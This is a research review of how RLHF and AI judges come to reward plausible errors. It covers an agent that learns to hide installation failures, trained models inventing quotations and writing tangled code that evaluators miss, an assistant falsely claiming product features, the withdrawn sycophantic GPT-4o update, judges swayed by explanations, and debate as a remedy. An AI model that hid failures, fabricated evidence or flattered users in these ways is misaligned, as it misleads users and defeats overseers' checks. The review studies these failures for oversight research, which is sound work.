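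| Answers to choose from | Chance that the chosen answer is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 15% |
| 16 | 33% |
| 64 | 80% |

When the reward model chooses among four answers, it usually picks a correct one. A set of 64 will probably include at least one of the rare persuasive errors, and the reward model picks it. A developer who tested the reward model only on typical answers would miss this problem.

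Shapira and colleagues point out that the same thing can happen in training. A few wrong answers with extremely high scores can reverse the direction of change as optimisation pressure grows. They also tested their account on models' agreement with users' false beliefs. Reward models often scored agreement above correction, and this shifted the trained model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

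### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters may misjudge a model because they are careless or biased, but they can also be misled when they reason perfectly well. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study a rater whose only handicap is not seeing everything the model did. The rater considers what might have happened, given what is visible, and judges accordingly:

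apparent value = sum over possible events of (rater's probability for the event × its true value)

Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so it trains the model to maximise the apparent value as if it were the true value.

In the main example, an AI agent installs two pieces of software, and the rater reads only a log of the results. The second installation may fail, and the agent can either let the log show any error message or add a short command that hides it. If the log doesn't mention the second program at all, the rater can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install it.

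Suppose a visible failure is worth −4, a hidden failure −5 (because the user doesn't know about it) and no attempt 0. A rater who sees a silent log and thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure values it at 0.2 × −5, or −1. That is better than the −4 for an honest error message, so training teaches the agent to hide its errors, even though a hidden failure is the worst of the three outcomes. Training stops favouring hiding only if the rater thinks the chance of a hidden failure is greater than 80%. When Lang and colleagues trained simple agents on their own version of the problem, the agents switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the level of suspicion that the theory predicts.

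The general result follows from one equation. *Overestimation* is how far the rater's judgment exceeds the true value, averaged over everything the model does, and *underestimation* is how far it falls short:

apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation

If no model is both truly best and best in the rater's eyes, the one that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the one that is truly best. Its apparent value minus its true value is therefore larger, so the rater must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first change *deceptive inflation*. They call the second *overjustification*, meaning that the model spends effort on looking good that it should have spent on the task. They compare it to a doctoral student who describes last week's work in such detail that the supervisor is well informed but the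 meeting has no time left to discuss what to do next. A model that pads each answer with reasoning to reassure a sceptical rater would be making the same mistake.

Deceptive inflation occurs when a model's behaviour leads to false beliefs that raise its reward, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive.

A rater with three minutes to check a long story is in much the same position as the reader of the log, although Lang and colleagues model missing information rather than a lack of time. They regard their assumptions as optimistic because, in practice, raters also make reasoning errors. The one exception is a rater who knows exactly how the model behaves, including how often it hides failures. For that rater, the apparent value would equal the true value on average, but Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic.

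A developer who knows what raters can see, and what they believe about the rest, could correct for both when learning the reward. In three of four small tests, this correction produced the best behaviour where ordinary RLHF had failed. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors, so the developer could not tell from the ratings that raters valued succeeding with the command and succeeding without it differently.

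### Wrong answers before and after training

When answers are simply right or wrong, overestimation means approving wrong ones. The overall approval rate is then

approval = accuracy × hit rate + (1 − accuracy) × false positive rate

If training raises approval without raising accuracy, raters must be accepting more of the right answers, more of the wrong ones, or both. Wen and colleagues measured this by having people judge models' answers before and after RLHF.

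The first task used the long stories described at the start of the report. Each question had two options, the right answer and the wrong answer that had tempted the most people. The model, a version of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, had to choose one and argue for it. In the second task, a model of similar size wrote programs to solve competition problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the tests for its problem, an average of 34.

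The researchers used three training rewards:

- **Task-specific reward for reading:** a reward model learned from people's judgments of arguments about such stories, collected in an earlier experiment without a time limit.
- **General reward for reading:** a reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.
- **Reward for programming:** a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, people had checked programs with only 2.4 simple tests on average, and this rule matched their verdicts almost as well as they matched one another's.

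Thirty-five native English speakers from a freelancing site, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They saw the whole story, had three minutes for each answer, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program, could write and run their own tests, and earned up to $9 for a confident, correct verdict. The researchers had already dropped ten of the 45 people they first hired for reading, especially those who blindly agreed with the model, and ten of the 20 hired for programming.

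The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task. Evaluators did not know which model had written an answer and never saw the same question twice. They gave their confidence that each answer was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval. The researchers calculated the false positive rate using only questions that both versions of the model had got wrong, so a change in question difficulty could not explain the result.

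| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Answer accuracy barely changed in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, evaluators judged answers less accurately than chance after training. If about half of the model's answers were right both before and after, the figures imply that acceptance of right answers fell by roughly 10 points while acceptance of wrong ones rose by more than 20. Evaluators would then have been more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one, which is close to what the strong form predicts. However, nobody compared a persuasive error with a plain correct answer to the same question.

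The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so a few gullible people could not have produced these results. With only ten programmers, the increase in programming was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Evaluators did not put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

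#### How the trained models misled people

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained one did so more convincingly. On a question about open-access publishing, it defended a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of statistics, and the evaluator accepted the answer because of the figures. The trained model also argued more consistently. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error.

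Training also made wrong programs harder to catch. The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test the evaluator wrote, whereas the untrained model's typically failed the first one. In one case, the evaluator caught the untrained model's program, which passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but missed the trained model's, which passed only 26.8%. The trained model wrote more tangled code with fewer separate functions, so evaluators could not follow the logic and had to rely on their tests.

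As a check, the researchers trained the models on correctness instead and had people judge 160 of the questions. This time accuracy improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. Approval rose only slightly or fell, partly because training hadn't rewarded the reading model for explaining itself well, so its arguments often left evaluators unsure. A developer who relied on approval would therefore have chosen the models that misled people.

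### What the models and reward models could not see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 conference paper, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that much of this result may come from faults in the training set-up. They reproduced part of the experiment: with the general reward, the training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the original starting model picked B 88.5% of the time.

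A likely reason was in the code, which cut each story off after 482 tokens during training, about a tenth of the average length. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, it judged that about 86% to 88% lacked enough information to settle the questions. For most questions, the model could only guess and invent support for its guess.

The reward models had even less information, because their input didn't include the story. They scored each argument using the question, the two options and the model's reply. A reward model without the story can learn what convincing arguments look like, but can't check them against the text.

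Chandna and colleagues also object that the paper does not disclose these limits. That is not quite fair, since a table in the appendix lists the task-specific reward model's inputs, which do not include the story. But a reader could easily miss this, and the table does not show that the stories were cut short for the model that answered the questions.

To test whether these limits mattered, Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, and replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original.

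They then restored the shortened stories and the uninformed reward model but kept the other changes. Accuracy was little better than guessing, so access to the story accounts for most of the gain. However, the training reward and accuracy no longer moved in opposite directions. This conflicts with their summary, which attributes the earlier divergence entirely to the missing text. Either the newer model or the new instructions must also have helped remove it, but they did not test the two separately.

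#### What they did not rerun

The re-examination covers one of the three training rewards. Each run needed eight specialised processors for about three days, and the researchers had a limited academic budget. They did not retrain a model with the task-specific reward, but they expect it to have the same problems because its reward model never saw the stories either. For programming, they found that the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They did not repeat that training but would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

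Most importantly, they did not repeat the human evaluation with the corrected model. It still answered more than a quarter of the questions incorrectly, and nobody has measured how often people would accept those answers. The corrected model could be more accurate than the original and also more convincing when it is wrong.

#### The original researchers' reply

The original researchers replied that they had used flawed supervision on purpose, to see what happens when a model learns from imperfect judges. They neither instructed the model to deceive people nor directly rewarded it for doing so. In their view, if a model learns to satisfy a flawed reward model and then misleads real people, its developers did not intend that behaviour. They said leaving out the story imitated people who don't have time to check a long text, as earlier oversight experiments had done. They also said that popular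 training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

This is a reasonable defence of using a weak reward model, but not one this weak. An evaluator with three minutes can look up a quotation, and the judges in the earlier experiments had help, such as a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. The reply is less convincing about the model's own access to the story, because raters' lack of time is no reason to stop the model from reading the text it is answering questions about. A company with a small budget might well make that mistake, but the result would then apply to training on questions the model can't answer, not to RLHF in general.

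### Which questions the model can solve

The invented rater from the start of this section could have produced both results. With shortened stories, the model can't solve most questions, and its guesses are right half the time. It can raise its reward on those questions only by polishing its guesses, which lifts average approval from 47.5% to 72.5%. With the full story, the model can also work out the answer. That raises approval of a polished reply from 72.5% to 85%, so training improves the model's accuracy.

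The reward model's lack of information causes a separate problem. If it gives a polished answer the same score whether the answer is right or wrong, a model that has read the whole story gains nothing from answering correctly, unless right answers are easier to argue for. In the original study, rewarding true correctness improved accuracy. If that run used the same shortened stories, the model could have become more accurate even with partial information, but the reward model's scores did not train it to do so.

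The disagreement is largely about how many questions in ordinary training resemble those in the original experiment. Few developers would hide the source text from a model, but models also lack information for reasons that are harder to avoid. A question may have no known answer, or it may depend on personal details the user never mentioned. Better models can solve more of the questions, but developers then give them harder ones, which raters will also find harder to check.

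### An assistant that doesn't know what it is selling

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) controlled what information the model had. An AI assistant helped a customer choose among three products. The customer wanted a particular feature but could see only the prices. The researchers told the assistant that the cheapest product had the feature, told it that the product lacked the feature, or left this information out. They compared a small Llama 3 model before and after training for the customer's immediate satisfaction.

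| What the assistant knew about the feature | What it told the customer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Product has it | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Unknown | Uncertain | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| Product lacks it | Product has it | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Product lacks it | Product lacks it | 61.9% | 25.8% |

In the "unknown" rows, training replaced most admissions of ignorance with confident claims, as in the worked example for questions the model can't solve. In the other two rows, the assistant had the right answer and usually gave it before training, but usually gave a wrong one afterwards. The strong form predicts this damage. The correct answer was disappointing, and better presentation could not make it as welcome as the false one.

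Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model "believed" from the probabilities it assigned to multiple-choice answers about the product. Training had not made these beliefs much less accurate, but it had made the model's statements to customers less connected to the facts. This differs from the experiment with shortened stories, where the model mostly lacked the information needed to answer.

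The shopping task rewards dishonesty unusually well, since the customer can check only the price before giving feedback. It closely matches the theory of raters who see only part of what happened, but not the situation of a paid rater who can look up the product.

### The withdrawn ChatGPT update

The best-known case from a deployed system is the update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that this behaviour was unacceptable and had changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

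OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the cause. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the worked example, this corresponds to the new signal raising the reward for pleasing answers relative to correct ones.

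OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolated the new signal. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, which made sycophancy worse in some cases. The episode shows that a model can become much more sycophantic after a change in training that includes user feedback, but not how much of the change the feedback caused.

Before release, automated evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The trial could hardly have exposed the sycophancy, since it measured the same kind of approval that training had just increased.

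Evidence from other deployed models is harder to interpret. Shapira and colleagues note that sycophancy often increases after training on people's preferences, but that most of this evidence is observational. It doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the reward model or the training method.

### Feedback from users and from paid raters

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has taught deployed systems to mislead people. They doubt only that the experiment shows much about training on paid raters' judgments, which they consider different from users' feedback in important ways.

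There are good reasons to expect chatbot users' ratings to differ from paid raters'. Users often ask a question because they don't know the answer, and they are the ones a reply may flatter or agree with. They also choose when to rate a reply and have no instructions for doing so. Paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions, under guidelines that can require checking facts. The developer can also test them on questions with known answers and dismiss those who approve everything.

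However, Sharma and colleagues and Hosking and colleagues found that agreement or an assertive tone can sway paid raters too. Raters with a three-minute limit may also check less than a user who needs the answer for something important.

The two reward models used for the reading task in the experiment by Wen and colleagues allow a rough comparison of quick and careful ratings. The general model was based on ratings from users of a public website, who often spend about a minute on a comparison, and the task-specific model on ratings from recruited evaluators with no time limit. Training with either one raised the false positive rate by about 24 points. But neither reward model could see the story, so the more careful ratings had little chance to make a difference. A fair test would give both reward models the full text and repeat the human evaluation.

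Unlike paid raters, users often find out later whether an answer was right. A customer who buys a television for a feature it lacks will notice at home, but a thumbs-up given in the shop records only their earlier satisfaction. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawn update, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

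## AI models as overseers

Expert judgment is slow and expensive. For *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts in mathematics and theoretical computer science spent more than 1,000 hours grading about 1,300 proofs written by AI models. Developers therefore often use a model as the judge, both in training and when testing a finished system. Some use a reward model, and others ask a general language model to read an answer and give a verdict, as in the experiments below.

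An AI judge doesn't get tired, can read a long explanation in seconds and often has more information to draw on than a human rater. If human raters accept plausible errors only because they are rushed or uninformed, a capable model should accept fewer.

### Explanations of answers about images

Cai and colleagues tested 14 models as judges of answers to 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini, one of the 14 judges, had produced the answers, 84 of them right and 96 wrong. For each question, the judge saw the image and the proposed answer, then rated the answer as definitely correct, probably correct, probably incorrect or definitely incorrect.

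The answers stayed the same while the accompanying text varied. It could be a plain justification, the reasoning the model wrote in reaching its answer, or an argument that used one of 41 persuasion techniques, from expert endorsement to threats. The two controls were text that mentioned "relevant factors" but nothing specific to the image, and reasoning taken from a different question.

| Text shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Change in c | Change in d′ |
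|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 57.6% | | |
| Plain justification | 87.4% | 70.3% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Reasoning | 88.3% | 71.4% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive argument | 87.4% | 70.1% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Empty text | 74.9% | 54.5% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Reasoning from another question | 46.0% | 25.5% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

Plain justifications lowered the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers by 12.7 points, and reasoning lowered it by 13.8, about as much as the persuasive arguments did (12.5). The judges became more willing to accept answers in general (their criterion fell by about 0.4), while the changes in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (discriminability) were all small enough to be due to chance. Because the judges also accepted more right answers, overall accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%.

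The controls suggest that judges respond to how well an explanation fits the answer. Empty text made them only very slightly stricter, but reasoning from another question made them reject more than half of the right answers, even though it was irrelevant to whether those answers were right.

Explanations also changed verdicts that judges had seemed sure of. Judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without an explanation when those answers came with a plausible one, compared with 10% when they came with empty text. Knowing the answer protected judges only partly. On 70 easy questions, which the judges could answer correctly 93% of the time, persuasive arguments still reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

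The effect may be larger in ordinary use, where chatbots give the explanation and answer as a single reply. When six of the judges saw them that way, explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers by 20 to 23 points out of 100, compared with about 14 when the two were separate. Visible evidence also added to the effect. In a test with questions about objects in photographs, judges rejected 73% of wrong answers without an explanation, 57.5% with one, and 50% when a red box also marked the object that the wrong answer named.

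#### Two models that resisted

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly stricter with any text that belonged with the answer, including empty text, so the content of the explanation hardly affected it. Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but empty text also helped it. On questions about objects in photographs, however, Luna rejected slightly fewer wrong answers with explanations than without.

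Being able to answer the questions did not by itself make a judge resistant to justifications for wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash answered 74% of the questions correctly, the highest score of any judge, yet plain justifications reduced its rejection of wrong answers from 41% to 33%. Luna answered only 47% correctly. Rejection rates fell most among openly available models, by about 20 points on average.

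All the judges ran at the lowest reasoning setting available, so the experiment may underestimate what the commercial models can do. But when Cai and colleagues asked six open models to reason before giving a verdict, explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers by about 11 points.

#### Warnings and solving the problem first

Cai and colleagues also tried adding a sentence to the judges' instructions. The ten models in this test rejected 40.2% of wrong answers when shown no explanation and 24.4% when shown a persuasive one. Warning them that the explanation might bias or persuade them raised the second figure to only about 25%. Telling them to work out their own answer first raised it to 27.5%, and telling them to be conservative about accepting answers raised it to 30.4%.

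The conservative instruction also made judges reject more right answers (14.3%, up from 11.3%). Discriminability, calculated from these averages, is between 0.5 and 0.6 with no explanation, with a persuasive one, and with either of the two best instructions. The instructions therefore undid part of the change in criterion without making the judges better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The conservative instruction's effect also varied by model, raising one model's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowering another's by one point.

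### When the judge sees the model's reasoning

On questions without images, the effect of showing the reasoning depends much more on the judge. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had ten models judge a small model's answers to 500 factual questions, with and without seeing its reasoning. Only 23% of the answers were right. The figures below, calculated from the published results, cover four of the ten judges.

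| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% | 1.02 → 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 89% → 83% | 30% → 29% | 1.73 → 1.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% → 75% | 45% → 23% | 1.49 → 1.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% | 1.88 → 1.59 |

Tu and colleagues conclude that reasoning easily misleads weak judges, while strong ones can partly use it as evidence. DeepSeek-V3.1's verdicts were right 63% of the time without the reasoning and 76% with it. But three quarters of the answers were wrong, so any judge that became stricter would be right more often. None of the four strong judges got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and with only 116 right answers, the small decreases in this ability may be due to chance. The reasoning seems to have made the strong judges stricter about all answers, including right ones.

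That suspicion may have been a reaction to visibly weak reasoning. When the answers and reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a much stronger model, every judge accepted more wrong answers after seeing the reasoning. This is a concern for training because developers want judges for their newest models, which write the most convincing reasoning.

### Grading mathematical proofs

A judge that already has the right answer can ignore the explanation. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, built a grader that checks a model's final answer to a competition problem against the known solution. It accepted 1 of 275 wrong answers and 517 of 525 right ones. Proofs are harder to grade because the argument itself has to be right.

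One AI proof grader, given a reference solution and marking guidelines, agreed closely with experts about which models were better. Across 14 models, the correlation between its average scores and the experts' was 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. Across 170 systems under development, it was 0.87. But averages over many proofs hide mistakes on individual ones, and a grader that scored every proof a point too high would have the same correlation. In a separate test, models graded single proofs on a four-grade scale without reference solutions or guidelines, and the best model chose the correct grade only 54% of the time.

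Luong and colleagues recommend using their grader alongside human checks, since it sometimes missed high-level logical errors and was too harsh on correct but unconventional proofs. *Hyperagents* (2026) found that the grader also often marked nearly correct proofs as fully correct.

#### Credit for impressive but invalid arguments

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, measured how much reference material helps AI models grade proofs. Experts scored 435 AI-written proofs from 0 to 7. The best automatic grader gave OpenAI's o3 a reference solution and a marking scheme, and took the median of five runs. Its scores differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average and were not systematically high or low. Without the reference material, o3 overrated the weakest proofs, those the experts had given 0 to 2, by an average of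 1.7 points.

Even with the reference material, the grader sometimes rewarded proofs for looking right. Ma and colleagues inspected 50 proofs on which it disagreed with the experts and found that it gave credit for sophisticated methods even when the central claims were false. It also rewarded proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme, and treated fatal errors as minor gaps. It gave too little credit about as often as too much.

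The grader also did well at picking the best of several proofs, where a few persuasive errors can do the most damage. Its choices from sets of 16 averaged 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for the best possible choices and 2.48 for a version of o3 that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the grader would remain reliable in training, which puts more pressure on a grader than choosing among 16 attempts.

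The AI judges in the university-level test by Gonzalez and colleagues were more lenient. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, while the seven AI judges passed between 72.2% and 90.2%. The best judge, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 38% of the proofs that the experts failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 75%. The published rates imply a d′, which measures discernment, of about 1.7 for GPT-5.2 Pro and 1.3 for Llama 4 Maverick. Their criteria, which are lower for more lenient judges, were about −0.5 and −1.3, so the two differed more in leniency than in discernment. The pass mark was 0.9 out of 1, so some of the failed proofs fell just short of it.

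Two of the judges gave slightly higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting, though typesetting accounted for only about 3% of the variation. Judges tended to overrate proofs in combinatorics, but several were harsher than the experts in complex analysis, where experts accept proofs that omit standard steps. Giving GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter and more specific marking scheme did not bring its scores closer to the experts'.

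### Machine-written text

AI judges grade machine-written text more accurately than human-written text. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 224 real high-school exam answers with 224 that models wrote in the style of students. Gemini 3 Pro's score differed from an expert's by at least two points on 29% of the real answers and 13% of the machine-written ones. A second human grader who checked 50 of the real answers never differed from the first by that much. When Gemini's score was far from the expert's, it had often given partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there or overlooked gaps in the logic. Testing AI judges only on machine-written answers may therefore overstate how reliable they would be in a classroom, although the answers they judge during the training of other models are machine-written.

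The evidence that models favour their own writing is mixed. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes that a model may prefer its own text simply because the text is better, so tests for favouritism need to account for quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used reference judgments to do this and found that two reasoning models preferred their own answers more often than those judgments justified. Gonzalez and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each proof and found almost no preference for proofs from the same family of models.

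In the study by Ma and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro overrated its own proofs by 1.42 points, far more than it overrated other models' proofs. DeepSeek R1 overrated its own by 0.99, but it overrated Gemini's by almost as much (0.96), and o3 did not overrate its own. Some apparent self-preference may be a preference for model-written text in general. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models tend to favour such text, with no detectable extra preference for their own. Like a general distrust of machines, this preference would matter mainly in training that mixes human and machine answers.

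### AI judges compared with people

Explanations make most AI judges, like people, more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. When Kim and colleagues added explanations to a chatbot's answers, people agreed with right answers 9 points more often and with wrong ones 7 points more often. In tests by Cai and colleagues, plain justifications raised AI judges' agreement by 11 points for right answers and 13 points for wrong ones. The two studies used different questions, and Cai and colleagues tested no human judges, so we can't tell from these figures whether people or AI judges are easier to mislead.

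AI judges can also miss what an explanation leaves out. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three newer models, including GPT-6 Luna, judged explanations of why a system had denied a request. Each denial had several grounds, so an explanation could give true reasons and still omit one that would block the request again. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings barely distinguished explanations that would help the person succeed from those that wouldn't, scoring 0.56 to 0.62 on a measure where guessing would score 0.5. When asked instead whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request approved, two of the judges scored 0.97 and 0.92, but the third scored only 0.67.

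Other human weaknesses carry over less clearly to AI judges. Irrelevant neuroscience makes explanations more appealing to people, but when Tu and colleagues inserted true but irrelevant facts into a model's reasoning, nearly all the AI judges became more likely to reject the answer. The comparison is imperfect because those facts interrupted the reasoning, whereas the neuroscience was written to fit the explanation.

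*Judge AI* (2026) tested language models on legal cases from earlier experiments with professional judges and law students. Legally irrelevant sympathy influenced the judges, but not the students or the models. Models and people may also react differently to an algorithm's poor record. People in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues became less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing its errors, whereas the older models tested by Bo and colleagues often bet on an algorithm even when its record was worse than a human expert's.

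### Standards learned from human ratings

Developers often check an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with people's, and Tu and colleagues cite several studies in which strong models agreed well with human preferences. Such agreement is evidence of accuracy only where the people are right. A judge that matched the evaluators' verdicts exactly in the experiment by Wen and colleagues would accept most of the trained reading model's wrong answers. Agreement with experts who had plenty of time, as in the studies of proofs, is a better test.

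A model trained on human ratings can pick up the raters' biases, and reward models do penalise hedging, as raters do. It is less clear whether AI judges' leniency towards answers with explanations also comes from ratings. In ordinary text, explanations usually accompany answers that someone believes are true, so a model could learn that association without seeing any ratings. None of these experiments compared the same judge before and after training on human feedback.

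A bias in an AI judge is harder to average out than differences between raters. If a judge's errors were independent across runs, averaging five runs would cut the typical error by more than half. When Ma and colleagues averaged five runs of their proof grader, the error fell by only about 8%, from 1.27 points to 1.17. This implies that roughly four fifths of the squared error was shared by all the runs, though some of that may come from mistakes in the experts' scores. Different raters might disagree about a misleading proof, but repeated runs of one model will often make the same mistake, which a model trained against that judge can learn to exploit.

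## Ways to help overseers reward correct answers

Overseers often accept plausible errors because they have heard only one side, cannot follow the reasoning, or lack the time or incentive to check it. Researchers have tried to change each of these conditions. A remedy that only makes overseers stricter also makes them reject more correct answers, so the main test is whether they get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

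### Adding an opponent

A rater who reads a single explanation sees only the case for the answer. In *debate*, two AI models argue for opposing answers, or one proposes an answer and the other criticises it, and a judge decides who is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2018, hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute. If so, a judge who could not find an error alone might recognise it once an opponent pointed it out, and a model trained to win debates would do best by giving correct answers. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model, the consultant, argues for an answer and the judge may question it. In many experiments, they assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

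Early results on debate were mixed, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Short debates about long stories did not help people answer questions about them. In later experiments, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In that setting, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that judges became more accurate when the models had practised winning debates. But these judges saw only the quotations the debaters chose to show them, so debate may have helped mainly by supplying evidence. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) found that when judges and debaters had the same information, debate did not consistently do better than a judge answering alone.

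#### Human judges

Carro and colleagues tested debate on little-known scientific and technological developments. Each participant in the debate group chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which implies that 15 more of the group's 92 participants chose correctly after the debate. In the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

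The debate group's improvement is statistically significant, but the group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. Its final accuracy of 57.6% among 92 people is not clearly better than guessing, and the nine-point difference between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance. The experiment is better evidence that debate corrects mistaken beliefs than that it makes people reliable judges.

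Combining several people's verdicts produced better results. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another did not raise accuracy further. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61% of all verdicts after the debate were correct, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A developer could therefore discard hesitant verdicts, but that would probably remove many of the hardest questions from the training data.

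#### AI judges

The same debates had less consistent effects on AI judges.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. Most of the AI judges already knew the answers to most questions, which left little for a debate to correct. In another test, the researchers instructed half of the judges to start from a false belief, which put average accuracy near 50% before the debate. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy to 60.1% and GPT-4o's to 60.9%, but barely changed the accuracy of the other three commercial models. The title's claim that weaker AI models do not correct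 their judgments is therefore too broad, although a developer could not assume that any particular model would benefit from debate.

Adding more judges is no substitute for adding an opponent. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small AI judges was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for its best single judge. The difference was small because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes. Discussion among the judges lowered accuracy. Carro and colleagues found a possible reason for this in panels of three copies of one model. When only one judge had the right answer, it gave that answer up in 26% of cases, but when only one judge had the wrong answer, it corrected it in only 18%. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

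#### What makes a critic useful

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave the judge and the debaters the same information. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, the strong model defended its own solution without a critic.

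The critic helped in three of the five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. In the three where it helped, the judge's false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of correct answers it rejected stayed about the same. The judge had therefore become better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, not just stricter.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at classifying answers as right or wrong and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the successful pairings, judges nearly always did some of their own checking. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge checked in 67% to 82% of the verdicts reviewed without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The judge apparently relied on the critic's opinion instead of working through the problem.

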